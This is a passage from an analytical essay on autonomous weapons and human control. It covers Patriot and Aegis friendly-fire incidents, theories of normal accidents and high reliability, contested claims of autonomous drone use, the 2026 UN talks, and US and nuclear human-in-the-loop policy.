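One compromise would allow automatic fire at ballistic missiles, which leave little time to respond and carry no crew, but require human approval to fire at anything that might be an aircraft. This rule would have made sense in the Tornado case, but it would not have saved Lieutenant White, because Patriot had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

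### Libya and the claim that the weapons are already here

Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* treats the UN experts' report as proof that autonomous weapons are "here now" and in use without regulation. It quotes the experts as saying fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged…by autonomous weapons systems". The ellipsis omits the experts' mention of large piloted drones.

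The campaign could make its case for a treaty without citing the Libya incident, since states can regulate a weapon before anyone uses it. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that by November 2026 activists were making the more modest claim that drones that strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widespread.

People who want more of these weapons also argue that they are already in use. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges the United States to start experimenting because Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Elsewhere, the paper says that nobody has fielded a drone with complete autonomy and that Russia's V2U comes closest. Even if Russia were fielding fully autonomous systems, that would not settle whether to ban or build them.

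### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a general explanation for such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, so there is little time to stop a mistake from spreading.

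A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff usually have time to fix a mistake. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that small faults in such a system will eventually combine into an accident nobody foresaw. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, even if they are rare. Extra safeguards can increase the risk by adding more parts that interact.

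White's death fits the theory well. A false track, matching reports from two batteries, an automatic mode and an ambiguous order combined within seconds. The Patriot failure at Dhahran fits less well, because the Army already knew about the clock error and could have prevented the failure.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, developed a more hopeful theory by studying air traffic control and American aircraft carriers, which were dangerous to run but had few serious accidents. They attributed the good records to overlapping checks, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and junior staff who could stop an operation. Even a junior sailor can halt a landing on a carrier, but nobody on the *Gettysburg* stopped the missile launch against two jets returning to one.

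The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose them as a hard test for Perrow because their safety record looked good, but he found many near-accidents that Perrow's theory explained better. One involved the B-52 bomber that Strategic Air Command kept flying near the warning radar at Thule as a safeguard, so its crew could report whether the base had been attacked or had only lost contact. In January 1968 the bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, the command would have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft, as it would in a Soviet attack.

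No nuclear bomb has exploded by accident and no false alarm has started a nuclear war, but this is weaker evidence for the hopeful theory than it seems. If the risk of accidental war had been constant at almost 4 per cent a year since 1949, by which time both superpowers had nuclear weapons, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one.

Paul Scharre applied both theories to autonomous weapons in *Army of None* (2018). He led the group that drafted the Pentagon's original policy on these weapons in 2012, according to *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), his annotated guide to the policy. He warned that a faulty autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until someone regained control, and that its copies would share the fault. If a confusing radar signal fools one crew in 100, for example, it will probably fool at most one of 60 crews that decide separately.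 If it fools the software on 60 automatic batteries, all 60 may fire.

Scharre thought the Navy's Aegis crews showed that a military could run a highly automated weapon reliably, but he doubted that others could easily match them, especially against an enemy trying to cause failures. Six years later, the *Gettysburg*, an Aegis ship, shot down an American jet. Its crew had trained too little with the rest of its carrier strike group, which suggests that a force can lose this reliability quickly.

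### A lesson drawn in three days

Three days after three American F-15Es were lost over Kuwait in March 2026, New Lines Magazine published a commentary and said in the headline that the incident "Points to the Peril of AI Systems". The text acknowledged that the cause was unknown and cited a report that blamed a Kuwaiti fighter. But it gave more weight to a "general consensus" that a Patriot was responsible, and asked why the software would mistake an F-15 for a ballistic missile. It also linked the loss to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons.

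Later evidence pointed to the fighter rather than Patriot. A call for allies to coordinate better would have made sense in either case, but a warning about Patriot's software would have made sense only if Patriot had been responsible. There was no evidence to support a warning about AI in either case.

Critics can also overstate an incident whose cause is known. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* describes the uncrewed boat that capsized a support boat off California as a "rogue drone", although an operator had accidentally unlocked its autonomous mode. The article's example from Iraq is stronger. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians there in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used. If that is true, the Pentagon cannot learn from those strikes whether the software contributed to the deaths.

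### The UN talks after November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Decisions require consensus, so any government can block them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by 2026. In August he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross renewed their appeal for new rules, according to the ICRC (2026).

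Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the treaty's review conference in Geneva start negotiations on binding rules. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to such rules. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

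The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid the veto, but the United States and Russia joined neither treaty.

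Rules limited to weapons that choose their own targets would not cover many of the incidents cited in support of such rules, including the strikes in Gaza and at Minab, which people approved. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) compared autonomous weapons with decision-support software and found that both affect the human role in targeting. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, which would cover both kinds of system. CSIS would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs other weapons, but only if it can do so without further human intervention.

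### American policy and the Washington hearing

*NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned the armed services committees that federal law does not clearly stop AI weapons from killing people "without real human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons is department policy, not law. It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons, but the deputy secretary can waive most of that review for an "urgent military need". In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

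Human Rights Watch (2023) called the current version of the directive an "inadequate response" to the risks. Just Security points out a practical gap in the rules for semi-autonomous weapons. If an operator sends a drone swarm to attack a formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, the directive does not make clear whether the swarm may search for them one by one.

The update that the White House ordered on 5 June 2026 was due by 3 September, with yearly reviews after that. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December. The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a mission statement about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly.

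On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including one each from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) that witnesses told Congress that day that human approval might not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions. A photograph above the article shows a Tomahawk launch on the day of the Minab strike. Minab supports the witnesses' warning, but speed was only part of the problem, because the people approving targets relied on the same outdated database as the software.

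### Pledges on nuclear weapons

Some nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia does not appear to have made a comparable pledge.

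The difference in wording between the American pledge and the statement by Biden and Xi matters because the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 began with the information sent to commanders. Petrov's job in 1983 was to inform his superiors, not to launch anything. The pledge would keep a person in a job like his, but the statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it could allow a computer to do that job.
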